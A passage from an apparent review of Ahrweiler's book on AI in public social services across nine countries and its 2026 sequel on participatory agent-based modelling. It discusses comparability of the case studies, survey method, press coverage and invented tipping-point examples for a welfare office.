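### Can the countries be compared?

Ahrweiler concedes that the case studies are hard to compare. The teams had different funding and different access to officials and recipients, and in some countries the political system was less open to participation, to questions about discrimination and to the views of minorities. The teams in Iran and Nigeria could not afford Safe Spaces workshops. Lockdowns restricted the work in Shanghai, and the American team lost key staff before it could hold its workshop in California. The subjects also range from a state's entire subsidy programme to a single nursing service.

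This affects the book's main comparison, because research methods differed between the countries as well as culture. The chapters on Iran and Nigeria are fairly optimistic about AI, and neither team held a workshop with vulnerable people. The Indian and German teams did, and they describe exclusion and unfair treatment in more detail. The workshops may have exposed failures that would otherwise have been missed, or the systems themselves may differ. Method is probably not the whole explanation, since the American chapter stresses bias even though its team held no workshop.

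Researchers will probably hear less criticism of the state where voicing it is risky, so an unfair system may look well accepted.

The surveys by Dong and colleagues show how easily a difference in method can look like a difference in culture. British respondents accepted 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, about twice the American figure. But without AI, the British claim took four weeks and the American one eight, so a week was a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American. For every 1% cut in waiting time, both groups accepted roughly 0.2 percentage points more wrongful rejections. The nine case studies have no shared question, so their results can't be corrected in this way.

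Ahrweiler's summaries sometimes add to the problem. For example, she describes acceptance of AI among old people in Shanghai as low, but Wu and Li found only that it had not risen significantly, so it could have been high throughout. For readers who want to compare countries, the chapters are a better starting point than her comparison table.

### Reviews and press coverage

Independent comment on the book is scarce. The *Journal of Social Work* has published a review ahead of print, but the index MetaTOC lists it as *Book Review*, without an abstract or any indication of the verdict. There is little sign so far that other researchers have used or disputed the book's findings.

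Most of the publicity comes from people connected with the project. Mainz University issued its press release through idw, a German science news service, on 20 March 2025, 17 days after publication. The Living Library's notice of the sequel, *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, repeats the publisher's abstract.

Ahrweiler has also tried to reach readers outside universities. Her novel *Angels and Other Cows* (2024) explores the project's questions through fictional cases in six countries and invites readers to respond. She plans to publish their responses in a closing novel due in 2027.

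### The 2026 sequel

The second volume, *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, appeared on 29 April 2026. Ahrweiler edited it with Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist at the University of Surrey, and computer scientists led the work. It relies on agent-based models, computer simulations in which many individual actors follow rules and researchers observe the overall result. Ahrweiler and Gilbert want to use these models to represent how welfare offices decide today, try out other rules and prepare AI prototypes. An office could then find out that a rule works badly before anyone loses a benefit because of it.

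The German model covers the asylum procedure. Ahrweiler planned to use it to find tipping points between two aims. One is refugees' agency, meaning faster entry into work and society. The other is the legitimacy of official decisions, meaning that they are correct and that someone is accountable for them.

A much simpler, invented example shows what a tipping point is. An office has 120 staff days a month and receives 100 applications, each of which takes one day to decide. It wrongly refuses five, and each wrongful refusal leads to an appeal that takes four more days, so the office uses all 120 days. AI then cuts the first decision to 0.8 days. If wrongful refusals rise to ten, the office still needs 120 days. If they rise above ten, a backlog grows even though each first decision is faster.

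Simulating individuals becomes useful when they behave differently from one another. Suppose half the refugees have a supporter, and only they appeal. With 15 wrongful refusals a month, the office now needs 110 days. It seems to be coping better, but seven or eight people a month are wrongly refused and never appeal. In a full simulation, refugees could also tell each other where to find help, so the number of appeals would change over time.

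Ahrweiler and Gilbert write in their preface that the models expose bottlenecks and conflicts over fairness that are often hidden in practice, but they give no figures there. Any such result depends on what goes into the model. In the invented office, it depends entirely on the four days for an appeal. Refugees can help get the rules right, since they know who appeals and why, but the modellers still need data on how often things happen and how long they take.

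The first part of the sequel has country chapters on Spain, Germany, Estonia, Iran and India. Ahrweiler had also announced a simulation of cash transfers in Nigeria and further analysis of the games for Ukraine and China, but none of these three countries has its own chapter.

A later chapter, by Erik Johnston and Reeham Mohammed, makes a good argument for participation. Georgia Tech's *Involving Communities in Model Design Could Reduce Bias in AI*, a news item from Mohammed's university, describes their work on calls to 311, the American number for non-emergency city services. Poor and ethnically diverse neighbourhoods often call less because of language barriers or distrust. A system trained on the calls could therefore treat these neighbourhoods as having fewer problems, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error. For another of their studies, Mohammed held focus groups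 with 57 people, but these were held at a higher education institution and were about AI there, so they provide little evidence about welfare.

In the first volume, the team promised a neural network for each of the nine countries, in addition to simulations. They would create an artificial population, work out what its members would receive under improved rules, and train the network on the results, so that it wouldn't learn from biased past decisions. But if people have agreed on rules precise enough to generate the training data, a welfare office could apply those rules directly, and claimants could read them. A neural network trained to imitate the rules would be harder to check and might make mistakes.

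It is unclear whether the team built the transparent AI prototypes that Ahrweiler and Gilbert still name as a goal in their introduction. The preface goes through the volume part by part and mentions no finished prototype for any country.
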